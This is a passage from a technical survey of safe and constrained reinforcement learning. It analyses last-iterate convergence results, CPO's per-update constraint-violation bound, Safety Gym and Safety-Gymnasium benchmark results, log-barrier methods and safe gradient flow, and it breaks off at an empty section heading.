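To guarantee anything about the final policy, a proof has to rule out oscillation. The usual method is regularisation, which adds terms to the Lagrangian that make the solution unique and pull the iterates towards it. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, regularise only the multiplier. They add (ω/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, which the multiplier update tries to minimise. For a given policy, the best multiplier is then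 max(J_C − d, 0)/ω, and substituting it leaves the objective

J_R − (1/(2ω)) max(J_C − d, 0)²

This is a quadratic penalty with weight 1/ω, so its solution still violates any constraint that limits reward, and ω has to be small to keep the violation small.

The theorem covers continuous states and actions and several constraints. It assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point and that it satisfies a gradient condition for every multiplier. With G for the length of the Lagrangian's gradient and Δ for the shortfall from its maximum, the condition is a relaxed form of gradient dominance:

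G^ψ ≥ αΔ − β

where ψ is between 1 and 2, α is positive and β is at least 0. A stationary point may fall short of the maximum by up to β/α.

With shared p, the duality gap is 0.390, so there is no saddle point. The gradient condition is also of little use, because at λ = 10 the Lagrangian at p = 0 is 3 below its maximum, and with a sigmoid β would therefore have to be at least 3α.

In their October 2026 paper on dual descent, Lu and colleagues list the bound by Montenegro and colleagues as 1/ε² gradient evaluations for tabular policies, with constants that may be infinite, and 1/ε⁶ for general policies. Mondal and Aggarwal improve the general rate to 1/ε⁴ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024), but only for a single constraint and with ε_bias at most of order ε⁶. Both results for general policies require Fisher non-degeneracy.

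Regularisation stops oscillation but doesn't remove infeasible local minima. Suppose the two-step example has an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 and ω = 0.1. Near p = 0, the multiplier settles at about 2. The entropy bonus pushes p up, but the other terms push it down much harder, and p settles at about 0.00000004. The last iterate then converges smoothly to a policy with twice the permitted cost, so a flat training curve is evidence that training is stable, but not that the policy satisfies the constraint.

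### The augmented Lagrangian method

In May 2026, Lu and colleagues proved a last-iterate guarantee for the augmented (penalised) Lagrangian method. In round t, the method maximises the augmented Lagrangian to within an error that shrinks as 1/t², then adjusts λ. After on the order of 1/ε² rounds, the final policy is within ε of the best reward and exceeds each threshold by at most ε.

This first result assumes a method that can maximise the augmented Lagrangian almost globally. Lu and colleagues supply one for tabular policies. The augmented Lagrangian is concave in the occupancy measure, and a form of projected gradient ascent gets close to the global maximum if every state has a positive starting probability. Its reward changes during training because the weight on cost depends on how far the current policy violates the constraint. The total number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶.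 Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends strongly on the smallest starting probability.

The result extends to log-linear policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. The rate stays at 1/ε⁶, but the policy-class error must be at most of order ε¹⁶. With ε = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of the rounding error in double-precision arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues also used the method to train nonlinear policies on continuous control tasks, where it performed about as well as established algorithms, but they don't prove a guarantee for those policies.

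### From dual descent to one update at a time

In their October paper, Lu and colleagues combine an entropy term with a quadratic term on the multiplier, and they need no coverage assumption. The final policy is again within ε of the best reward, with a violation of order ε.

This method produces its last iterate after the multiplier updates end, by fixing λ and training a policy for it from the original starting policy. In the version without a quadratic term on the multiplier, λ is the average of all earlier multipliers. The dual problem is convex, so averaging multipliers is harmless, unlike averaging policy parameters.

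The violation is at most of order (error in λ)/τ plus the weight of the quadratic term, where τ is the weight on entropy. Both weights have to be of order ε, so the multiplier must be accurate to about ε². The number of gradient evaluations depends on how thoroughly the algorithm trains the policy between multiplier updates:

| Policy updates per multiplier update | Bound grows as |
|---|---|
| enough to solve the problem accurately | 1/ε² |
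| 1, from any start | 1/ε⁵ |
| 1, after solving the first problem accurately | 1/ε^3.5 |
| 2, after solving the first problem accurately | 1/ε^2.75 |
| 3, after solving the first problem accurately | 1/ε^2.375 |

A single policy update can be enough because the multiplier moves slowly, so the best policy for the new multiplier is close to the best policy for the old one. An accurate start helps because each natural gradient update then roughly squares the remaining error instead of shrinking it by a constant factor.

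These rates assume tabular policies and exact values. For log-linear policies, the rate with one update is also 1/ε^3.5, provided the policy-class error is at most of order ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, that order is 10⁻⁴, which is a far weaker requirement than the augmented Lagrangian method's.

### Safety margins that shrink during training

An agent that learns in the real world can do harm while it trains. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) therefore bounds the sum of the positive parts of the violations over all T training episodes. In a tabular setting with a fixed episode length H and unknown transition probabilities, this total is, with high probability, at most a constant up to logarithmic factors. The totals for two earlier last-iterate methods could grow as T^0.93 and T^0.857.

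The algorithm tightens the threshold by a margin that shrinks as t^(−1/6), where t is the number of the episode, and regularises both the policy and the multiplier. In each episode, the violation is at most

max(optimisation and estimation error + regularisation error − margin, 0)

The proof uses a margin that shrinks no faster than the errors. Once the margin exceeds their sum, the violation is exactly zero. In earlier analyses, the sum of all margins only had to offset the sum of all errors, so individual episodes could still be unsafe.

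The constant can be very large. The argument works only after the margin has fallen to half the Slater margin, and until then Zuo and colleagues allow for the worst possible violation in every episode. With H = 2 and a Slater margin of 0.2, as in the two-step example, the margin takes about a trillion episodes to fall that far under their formula, even if the formula's unspecified constant is 1 and the logarithmic factor is left out. Violations stayed near zero in their experiments, but they had multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ to make it less conservative, so the experiments don't test the margin in the theorem.

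A second theorem states that after on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, the policy has zero violation and its reward is within order ε of the best. This rate seems to leave out the error from estimating the environment. By the paper's bounds, that error would still be of order √ε after that many episodes, which is larger than a margin of order ε. The schedule in the first theorem suggests that the number of episodes needed is closer to 1/ε⁶.

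The cap on the multiplier depends on the Slater margin, so before training starts, a developer needs to know how safe some policy can be. Overestimating the margin makes the cap too low, which can cause a violation, as with RCPO.

### Large state spaces

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends online learning beyond the tabular setting. Its first result assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The second allows more general critics that can represent the required value functions. In both, the policy is log-linear and the bounds depend on the complexity of the representation rather than the number of states.

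With high probability, the final policy's reward gap and its violation are both at most of order

ε + H^(5/3) ξ^(−1/3) ε_act^(1/3)

up to logarithmic factors, where ξ is the Slater margin and ε_act is the error from fitting each ideal policy update with a log-linear policy. The second term is again a floor. A tenfold reduction requires an ε_act a thousand times smaller. For H = 2 and ξ = 0.2, a floor of 0.01 requires ε_act of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, leaving out constants and logarithms.

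If the policy class can represent every update exactly, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁶ when the critic reuses old data and as 1/ε¹⁰ when it collects fresh data for each update. For tabular problems, the first rate improves on an earlier 1/ε¹⁴. Much of the improvement comes from keeping the cap on the multiplier fixed as ε shrinks. The 1/ε⁶ bound also includes a factor of H¹⁶/ξ⁶. For H = 2, ξ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 10¹⁵ episodes before constants, and a violation of 0.1 would still be half the threshold.

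Tran and colleagues tested the method on a small synthetic problem, where regularisation clearly reduced the swings in cost and reward. They plotted single runs because averaging over random seeds can hide oscillations, just as averaging over iterates does.

### Which policies the last-iterate theorems cover

| Result | Policies | Main conditions | Bound grows as | Violation of the final policy |
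|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro and colleagues | general | saddle point, gradient condition | 1/ε⁶ | ε, plus policy-class error |
| *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* | general, one constraint | Fisher non-degeneracy, tiny class error | 1/ε⁴ | ε |
| Lu and colleagues (May) | tabular, log-linear | coverage, tiny class error if log-linear | 1/ε⁶ | ε |
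| Lu and colleagues (October) | tabular, log-linear | Slater condition, small class error if log-linear | 1/ε^3.5 | order ε |
| Zuo and colleagues | tabular, online | Slater condition | 1/ε⁴ as stated | 0 |
| Tran and colleagues | log-linear, online | Slater condition, structured critics | 1/ε⁶ with exact updates | order ε, plus a floor |

The bounds count different things: gradient evaluations for Lu and colleagues, and episodes for Zuo and colleagues and Tran and colleagues.

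Only the first two results go beyond tabular and log-linear policies, and their conditions are hard to meet with a neural network. Lu and colleagues point out that Fisher non-degeneracy fails even for log-linear policies. It also fails at every parameter setting for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so some directions in parameter space have no effect on the policy. A weaker condition that ignores such directions might be enough for the proofs, but it would still fail where the softmax saturates. Tran and colleagues leave neural policies and critics to future work.

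## Constrained Policy Optimization: bounding the violation of each update

Most last-iterate guarantees exclude neural policies, and many allow unsafe policies during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) bound how far a single update can push the cost above the threshold, but they don't prove that training converges. Their bound holds for any policy class, including neural networks. They describe their algorithm, CPO, as the first general-purpose policy search method "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". But at the settings they used, the bound can exceed any cost that their tasks can produce.

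### How far one update can change the cost

Suppose an update replaces the policy π with π′. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra future cost of action a in state s compared with π's average action. Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives

Ā(s) = Σ π′(a|s) A(s, a)

By a known identity, the new policy's cost is exactly

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + Σ u′(s) Ā(s)

where u′(s) is the discounted frequency with which π′ visits state s. Nobody knows u′ without running the new policy. CPO therefore substitutes u, the visit frequencies of the current policy, which it can estimate from data it already has. The result is a surrogate for the new cost:

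J_C(π) + Σ u(s) Ā(s)

The surrogate's error is the sum of (u′(s) − u(s)) Ā(s) over all states. It is at most ε_C times the total absolute difference between the visit frequencies u′ and u, where ε_C is the largest absolute value of Ā(s).

To bound that difference, Achiam and colleagues use the total variation distance between the two policies in each state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If T is its average over the states that π visits, then

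Σ |u′(s) − u(s)| ≤ 2γT/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because the policies can choose different actions at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps in a discounted episode, and each different choice can change the states visited over about 1/(1 − γ) later steps.

Trust-region methods measure the change in a policy by KL divergence instead. If D is the average KL divergence, T is at most √(D/2), so

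J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + Σ u(s) Ā(s) + √(2D) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Over short episodes this kind of bound can be accurate. In the two-step example with shared p, the surrogate for a move from p to p′ is the tangent line

J_C(p) + (1.2 − 3.2p)(p′ − p)

and the true cost is lower by 1.6(p′ − p)². A two-step version of the bound allows an error of 2(p′ − p)², which is only slightly larger. As with successive convex approximation, the error is on the safe side in this example. Suppose instead that an episode cost 1 if both actions were 0 and nothing otherwise. From p = 0.6, the surrogate would then permit a move to p = 0.55, where the true cost is 0.2025, just above the threshold of 0.2.

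### The guaranteed update and the practical one

The bound leads directly to a safe update. Each new policy maximises the surrogate reward minus a penalty α√D, subject to

J_C(π_k) + Σ u(s) Ā(s) + β√D ≤ d

with β at least √2 γ ε_C/(1 − γ)². The left side is never below the true cost of the new policy, so the new policy is feasible. If the current policy π_k is feasible, the problem always has a solution, because staying at π_k satisfies the constraint. Starting from a feasible policy, every later policy is therefore feasible too, and reward never falls. This needs no convexity, coverage or constraint qualification.

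But the guarantee can hold even if the policy never improves. Achiam and colleagues note that the penalties are steep when γ is close to 1, so the steps might be small. Let M be the largest reward advantage in absolute value. The surrogate reward can then improve by at most √2 M√D/(1 − γ). If the developer sets α in advance to cover the worst case, the penalty is √2 γM√D/(1 − γ)², which is γ/(1 − γ) times as large. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 99 times the largest possible gain, so the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged. A coefficient that shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one would let the policy change somewhat, but it depends on a maximum over all states, which is impractical to compute for a robot.

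CPO therefore drops both penalties and limits the size of the step instead:

maximise Σ u(s) Ā_R(s)

subject to J_C(π_k) + Σ u(s) Ā(s) ≤ d and D ≤ δ

where Ā_R is the same average for reward. The set of policies with D ≤ δ is called the trust region. Without the term β√D, the constraint no longer covers the surrogate's error, so the new policy can be unsafe. Proposition 2 bounds its cost:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

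For CPO, Achiam and colleagues prove only a bound on how much each update can violate the constraints. They write that their method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but this is true only of the penalised update.

The proof uses only the two constraints, so the bound also holds for a policy that satisfies them without maximising the surrogate reward. π_k doesn't have to be feasible either, so violations don't add up from one update to the next as long as each update's optimization problem has a solution. But if the cost of π_k is too far above the threshold, the trust region may contain no policy that meets the surrogate constraint, and the proposition doesn't apply.

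Proposition 1 limits how much reward one trust-region update can lose, and this limit applies to CPO when π_k is feasible. Those losses can add up over many updates, so even together, the bounds on reward loss and constraint violation don't rule out a run that never converges or converges to a poor policy.

### How large the allowance is

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Proposition 2 allows the cost to exceed the threshold by up to about 1,400 times ε_C. A value of 0.1 for ε_C is not extreme, since it arises if, in a single state, an update adds ten percentage points to the probability of an action that costs one unit more than the alternative. The allowance is then 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

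The original experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the allowance about 5,630 times ε_C. In the Circle tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay within a narrower safe area. In the Gather tasks, it collects apples and avoids bombs.

| Task | Episode length | Cost limit | Allowance if ε_C = 0.1 | ε_C at which the allowance equals the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
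| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 563 | 0.0009 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 563 | 0.0018 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 563 | 0.0018 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 563 | 0.00002 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 563 | 0.00004 |

An allowance of 563 exceeds the cost any policy could incur in any of these tasks. It is this large partly because the formula ignores episode length. For the 15-step episodes of Point-Gather, a finite-horizon version of the argument gives an allowance of about 1.5, still 15 times the limit, if the policy changes equally at every step. The bound becomes useless mainly because of the long horizon. In the two-step example, δ = 0.01 limits the change in p to 0.071, and the allowance is at most 0.01, or 5% of the threshold.

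Shrinking the trust region reduces the allowance slowly, because the allowance scales with the square root of δ. Reducing the allowance from 140 to 1 at a fixed ε_C would take a δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice ε_C also tends to fall when the policy changes less, but the trust region doesn't ensure this, because it limits the average divergence while ε_C is a maximum over states. A state that accounts for 0.1% of the policy's time can have a KL divergence of up to 10 without pushing the average above 0.01, so the policy's behaviour there can change almost completely.

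### What the implementation adds

Solving the trust-region problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. The implementation approximates reward and cost by straight lines in the parameters, and the KL divergence by a quadratic. The approximate problem is convex, and with one constraint it has a closed-form solution. The multiplier comes from this problem afresh at every update, whereas RCPO adjusts a running multiplier. Four further steps deal with errors:

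| Step | What it does | Does Proposition 2 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled estimates | replace the exact cost, advantages and gradients | no |
| Line search | shortens the step until estimates of the surrogate constraint and the KL limit hold | only if the estimates are exact |
| Recovery step | ignores reward and reduces cost when the approximate problem has no solution | no |
| Cost shaping | adds the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost | yes, for the shaped cost |

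If the line search used exact values, any policy it accepted would satisfy both constraints of the trust-region problem, and Proposition 2 would apply however crude the linear approximation used to compute the step. Cost shaping is also sound in principle. The added term is never negative, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost below the limit keeps the true cost below it as well.

Sampling error is a more serious gap. Each Ant-Gather update used 100,000 steps, or about 200 full episodes. If the number of bombs per episode followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.03, or 16% of the limit, not counting any error in the estimated advantages. Achiam and colleagues found that, on the more complex robots, one standard setting for estimating advantages led CPO to overestimate the size of the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. They fixed this by discounting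 the cost advantages more heavily, a change the proposition doesn't cover.

The recovery step has the same weakness as the fallback in successive convex approximation, since it follows the local slope of the cost. With exact values and δ = 0.01, the two-step example gives these results:

| Starting p | What CPO does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | moves to 0.973, 0.947, 0.913 and 0.891, all feasible | 0.890 (safe) |
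| 0.8 | takes one recovery step to 0.854, then moves to 0.892 | 0.890 (safe) |
| 0.3 | takes recovery steps that lower p | 0 (unsafe) |
| 0 | stays there | 0 (unsafe) |

When CPO starts from a safe policy, it stops at the KKT point, whereas RCPO can go past it. The bound in Proposition 2 doesn't apply to the run from p = 0.3, because the trust-region problem has no solution at any update in that run.

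### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on all five tasks and compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and kept it close to that limit. The primal-dual method usually ended at a feasible policy but violated the constraint along the way. In Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method's cost rose sharply once the robot had learned to run, because the multiplier couldn't grow fast enough.

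Fixed penalties did worse than CPO. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 on the cost led to very unsafe policies, and a weight of 5 led to policies that earned no reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without requiring a tuned penalty weight.

In four of the five tasks, the main comparison plots the shaped cost that CPO constrains. A separate test of the true cost showed that shaping improved safety and that CPO came close to the limit even without shaping. These results were good evidence for the practical algorithm, but Proposition 2 can't explain them because they were far better than it could have predicted.

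### Safety Gym: a result that didn't carry over

Two years later, a larger test gave the opposite result. It used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes in every episode, so a policy can't memorise a safe route. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on the 18 tasks with constraints, using three random seeds for each. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 on its expected total cost.

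The results are scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 for both reward and violation. Violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO is based on.

| Method | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 |

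CPO removed only about half of TRPO's violation. Its violation was about 0.35 with each of the two simpler robots, but 1.065 with a four-legged robot. That was higher than the violation of PPO with no constraint, but lower than TRPO's 1.513, so CPO's constraint still had some effect.

The Lagrangian methods improved safety but reduced reward. On the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned an average reward of 0.0, so it was safe mostly because it didn't do the task. If the cost limit is a real requirement, failing at the task is still better than exceeding the limit.

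Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and note that their finding contradicts the 2017 result of Achiam and colleagues. They suggest that the new tasks are harder. Leaving out cost shaping and using only 30,000 steps (30 episodes) per update with the simpler robots may also have contributed. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 25, the average over 30 episodes would have a standard error of 4.6, or 18% of the limit. The line search can make matters worse because it accepts policies whose estimated cost is low, including some whose estimate is low by chance.

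Achiam (2021) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and prompted a shift towards Lagrangian methods with PID control.

### Trust-region methods in 2026

Later benchmarks extended Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023) added algorithms, robots, tasks and types of constraint. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym on a newer version of its physics simulator and analysed 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They warn that CPO's approximations can occasionally lead to inappropriate updates.

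Belouadah and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium for their comparison in 2026, again with a cost limit of 25. They included two successors to CPO. PCPO takes a step to improve reward and then projects the policy back onto the surrogate constraint. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region with a barrier term so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies. The table gives the average cost over the last 100 of 500 epochs, with five seeds and the extreme values removed:

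| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 15.9 | 25.5 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| CarButton | 33.3 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 24.8 | 22.0 |

CPO looks better here than in Safety Gym. It stayed well below the limit on Ant and Humanoid, where the constraint is on speed. It exceeded the limit on four of the seven tasks, mostly by small amounts but by 33% on CarButton, whereas the Lagrangian method was never more than 7% above it. C-TRPO, whose trust region is meant to exclude unsafe policies, exceeded the limit on three tasks. PCPO ended at 27.1 on PointGoal, slightly above CPO. Belouadah and colleagues tested these methods as baselines for their own, and different tuning might change the order.

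The benchmark's settings for CPO were γ = 0.99 and a trust region of up to 0.01, so Proposition 2 again allows a violation of 140 if ε_C is 0.1. The proposition applies to discounted cost, while the benchmark sums cost without discounting. The benchmark's limit of 25, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5, so the allowed violation is 56 times the limit. The observed violations are far smaller, but a developer could learn that only by measuring them.

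## Log barriers and safe gradient flow: keeping every policy feasible

Achiam and colleagues proved that every policy stays feasible, but only for a version of CPO whose steps may be too small to be useful. Log-barrier methods and safe gradient flow are also designed to keep every policy feasible, and their updates are easier to compute. Both start from a known safe policy and set the size of each update according to how far the policy's cost is below the threshold. The cost has to be estimated from sampled episodes, so the guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

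*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes safe exploration, where every policy during training must meet the constraint, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must. A robot that learns in a factory needs safe exploration, but safe convergence is enough for a policy that trains in a simulator.

### The log barrier

A log-barrier method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

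maximise B(θ) = J_R(θ) + η log(d − J_C(θ))

The difference d − J_C is the margin, and η > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. As the margin shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls to minus infinity. The gradient is

∇B = ∇J_R − [η/(d − J_C)] ∇J_C

This is the gradient of the Lagrangian with η/(d − J_C) as the multiplier. This multiplier rises as the policy approaches the threshold, whereas RCPO's rises only after a violation.

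In the two-step example, the barrier's maximum approaches the KKT point as η shrinks:

| η | Best p | Cost | Reward | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.183 | 0.100 | 0.595 |
| 0.001 | 0.891 | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.605 |
| KKT point | 0.890 | 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.606 |

A fixed η therefore reduces reward somewhat. Milosevic and colleagues avoid this bias by letting each update use only a fraction of the remaining cost budget. They enforce this limit with an ordinary penalty, which is also defined for unsafe policies, so their method aims at safe convergence.

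The barrier alone doesn't keep a policy safe, because a gradient step can cross it. From p = 0.95 with η = 0.01, one gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the policy to p = 0.868, where the cost is 0.237.

### Ni and Kamgarpour's step size

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prevent such jumps by estimating three quantities. From sampled episodes they compute a lower confidence bound a on the margin and an upper bound b on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step. A constant M bounds the curvature of the cost. The policy may then move at most a distance of

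a/(√(Ma) + 2b)

and a second limit shortens the step where the barrier's gradient changes quickly. A step of length s lowers the margin by at most bs + Ms²/2, which for the permitted s is at most a/2. If the bounds hold, one update can therefore use up at most half of the margin. With exact values and η = 0.01, the first step from p = 0.95 goes to 0.926, where the cost is 0.140.

The safety proof assumes a known starting policy with a positive margin and action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes an extended MFCQ, meaning that whenever the margin is below some fixed level, some direction increases it at a rate above a positive constant. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this condition, the policy can come within about e^(−1/η) of the threshold. The gradient divides by the margin, so estimating it accurately that close to the threshold would take a huge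 amount of data. With the condition, the margin stays above a multiple of η, and about 1/η⁴ episodes per update are enough. With q constraints and T updates, every policy is then safe with probability at least 1 − qTδ, where δ is the error probability of an estimate.

**Global optimality.** A second part of the theorem uses a form of gradient dominance for the barrier function. If J* is the best feasible reward of any policy, then

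J* − J_R(θ) ≤ qη + (policy-class error) + C‖∇B(θ)‖

so a policy with a small barrier gradient is nearly optimal. The total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶. Bai and colleagues need 1/ε⁴ for zero violation on average, and Ni and Kamgarpour describe the difference as the price of safe exploration.

The constant C is finite only if the policy class is Fisher non-degenerate, which most neural policies aren't. The safety guarantee doesn't use that assumption, so it can hold for a network even when the optimality guarantee fails. Ni and Kamgarpour also extend the result to tabular softmax policies, provided the second smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix stays positive. But each state contributes a zero eigenvalue, so the second smallest is zero whenever there are two or more states. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, but that also approaches zero as a policy becomes deterministic.

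In the two-step example with shared p, the method ends near a reward of 0.110, while J* is 0.5, and the policy-class error has to account for the difference. Staying feasible can also lower the reward directly. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy is feasible if p is at most 0.095 or at least 0.655. A run that starts at p = 0.95 and never leaves the feasible set stops at p = 0.655 with a reward of 0.345, although p = 0 is also feasible and gives a reward of 1.

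In a grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour's method stayed safe and converged to the optimal policy. An earlier barrier method with a fixed step size needed manual tuning to stay safe. As the theory predicts, the new method needed more samples per update near the threshold.

**Exploratory policies.** Some algorithms estimate gradients by running slightly altered copies of the policy, which can be unsafe even when the policy itself is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the barrier guarantee to these copies. Its method learns from human judgements instead of numerical rewards and costs. In the paper's experiments, the method kept a positive safety margin throughout. A primal-dual method came closer to the best reward but repeatedly crossed the safety threshold.

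The number of judgements grows as 1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of policy parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term doesn't depend on n. But ignoring constants, the second term is larger with only 1,000 parameters unless ε is below 10⁻¹⁵.

### Safe gradient flow

Safe gradient flow has no barrier function. At each update it looks for the direction ξ closest to the reward gradient that respects a limit on cost:

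minimise ½‖ξ − ∇J_R(θ)‖²

subject to α(J_C(θ) − d) + ∇J_C(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

It then moves the policy to θ + hξ. The constant α controls how fast the cost may approach the threshold, and the β term leaves room for curvature and estimation errors. Let L bound how fast the cost gradient changes. If h is below both 1/α and β/L, then with exact values

J_C(θ + hξ) − d ≤ (1 − αh)(J_C(θ) − d)

An update from a safe policy therefore uses up at most a fraction αh of the margin. In the two-step example with α = 1, β = 4 and h = 0.5, the first three updates move p from 0.95 to 0.923, 0.908 and 0.899. The cost rises from 0.096 to 0.144, 0.171 and 0.185, and then approaches 0.2.

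*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) turned this flow into a training algorithm for a single constraint, using only episodes from the current policy. With exact values, a policy is a fixed point of the update if and only if it is a KKT point. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), by the same researchers, then allowed several constraints and the reuse of episodes from earlier policies, and strengthened convergence in expectation to convergence with probability one.

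The equivalence between equilibria (points where ξ = 0) and KKT points requires MFCQ. An equilibrium is feasible even without MFCQ, because setting ξ = 0 in the constraint leaves J_C ≤ d. At an unsafe policy with zero cost gradient, no ξ satisfies the constraint, so the policy can't be an equilibrium. If the threshold is zero and costs are nonnegative, no policy has a positive margin, so the barrier is undefined. Safe gradient flow can get stuck at a zero-cost policy, as Jia and Grimmer's method does.

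The theorem on convergence with probability one adds two demanding conditions. First, the constraint on ξ must be strictly satisfiable even at unsafe policies in the region containing the parameters, which rules out infeasible stationary points. Second, the estimated direction must approach the true one, which generally requires more and more episodes per update.

### How many episodes each update needs

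With estimated values, the update can tolerate errors in the cost and its gradient of up to

E = [(1 − αh)(d − Ĵ_C) + (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖²]/(1 + h‖ξ‖)

where Ĵ_C is the estimated cost. Mestres and colleagues show that the next policy meets the constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the number of episodes N satisfies

N ≥ (2φ²/E²) ln(2/δ) and N ≥ (2nψ²/E²) ln(2n/δ)

φ bounds the absolute difference between an episode's cost and the threshold, ψ bounds each component of a gradient estimate from one episode, and n is again the number of parameters. This version applies to episodes from the current policy.

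In the two-step example φ is 0.8. With δ = 0.005, so that each update is safe with probability 99%, the first condition alone gives:

| p | Margin | Episodes per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.104 | 2,800 |
| 0.90 | 0.016 | 119,000 |
| 0.891 | 0.001 | 30 million |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many episodes, so in practice a run has to stop some distance from the threshold.

The required number of episodes depends on the estimated margin, which the developer learns only after sampling. For any fixed number of episodes N, the chance that the conditions hold and the next policy is still unsafe is at most 2δ. A developer who keeps adding episodes until the conditions hold loses that guarantee, because a lucky estimate can end the sampling early.

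Reusing old episodes provides more data, but the old policy chose its actions with different probabilities. The estimates correct for this by multiplying each episode's cost, for every action, by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's. If action probabilities can be as low as 0.1 and an episode has 50 actions, the worst-case bound on one weighted cost is 10⁵⁰ times the bound on the unweighted cost. Mestres and colleagues also give a tighter bound for old policies close to the current one.

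### Failure probabilities over a training run

For H updates and q constraints, the probability that every policy is safe is at least 1 − 2qHδ. With one constraint and δ = 0.005, the risk is at most 1% per update, and the bound reaches zero after 100 updates. The true probability may be higher. If each update failed independently with a probability of exactly 1%, the probability that every policy is safe would be 37% after 100 updates and less than one in a million after 1,500.

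The number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. Keeping a run of 1,500 updates safe with probability 95% requires a δ of about 0.000017, which raises ln(2/δ) from 6.0 to 11.7. Each update therefore needs about twice as many episodes for its cost estimate, whereas moving from p = 0.95 to p = 0.90 takes over 40 times as many.

### How close the runs get to a KKT point

The length of ξ measures how far a policy is from satisfying the KKT conditions. Mestres and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of ξ is at most ε for some iterate, after a number of updates that grows as 1/ε² when the noise level is fixed and well below ε. But the noise in the gradient estimates limits how small ε can be, and the bound applies to the best iterate rather than the last.

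The stated floor is proportional to the variance of the gradient estimates. But the proof bounds an average product by a square root, which should make the floor proportional to the standard deviation. Quadrupling the number of episodes would then halve the floor rather than quarter it. The November 2026 extension, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, has the slower rate, with a floor proportional to the estimators' bias plus a term of order 1/√N.

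### Experiments on safe gradient flow

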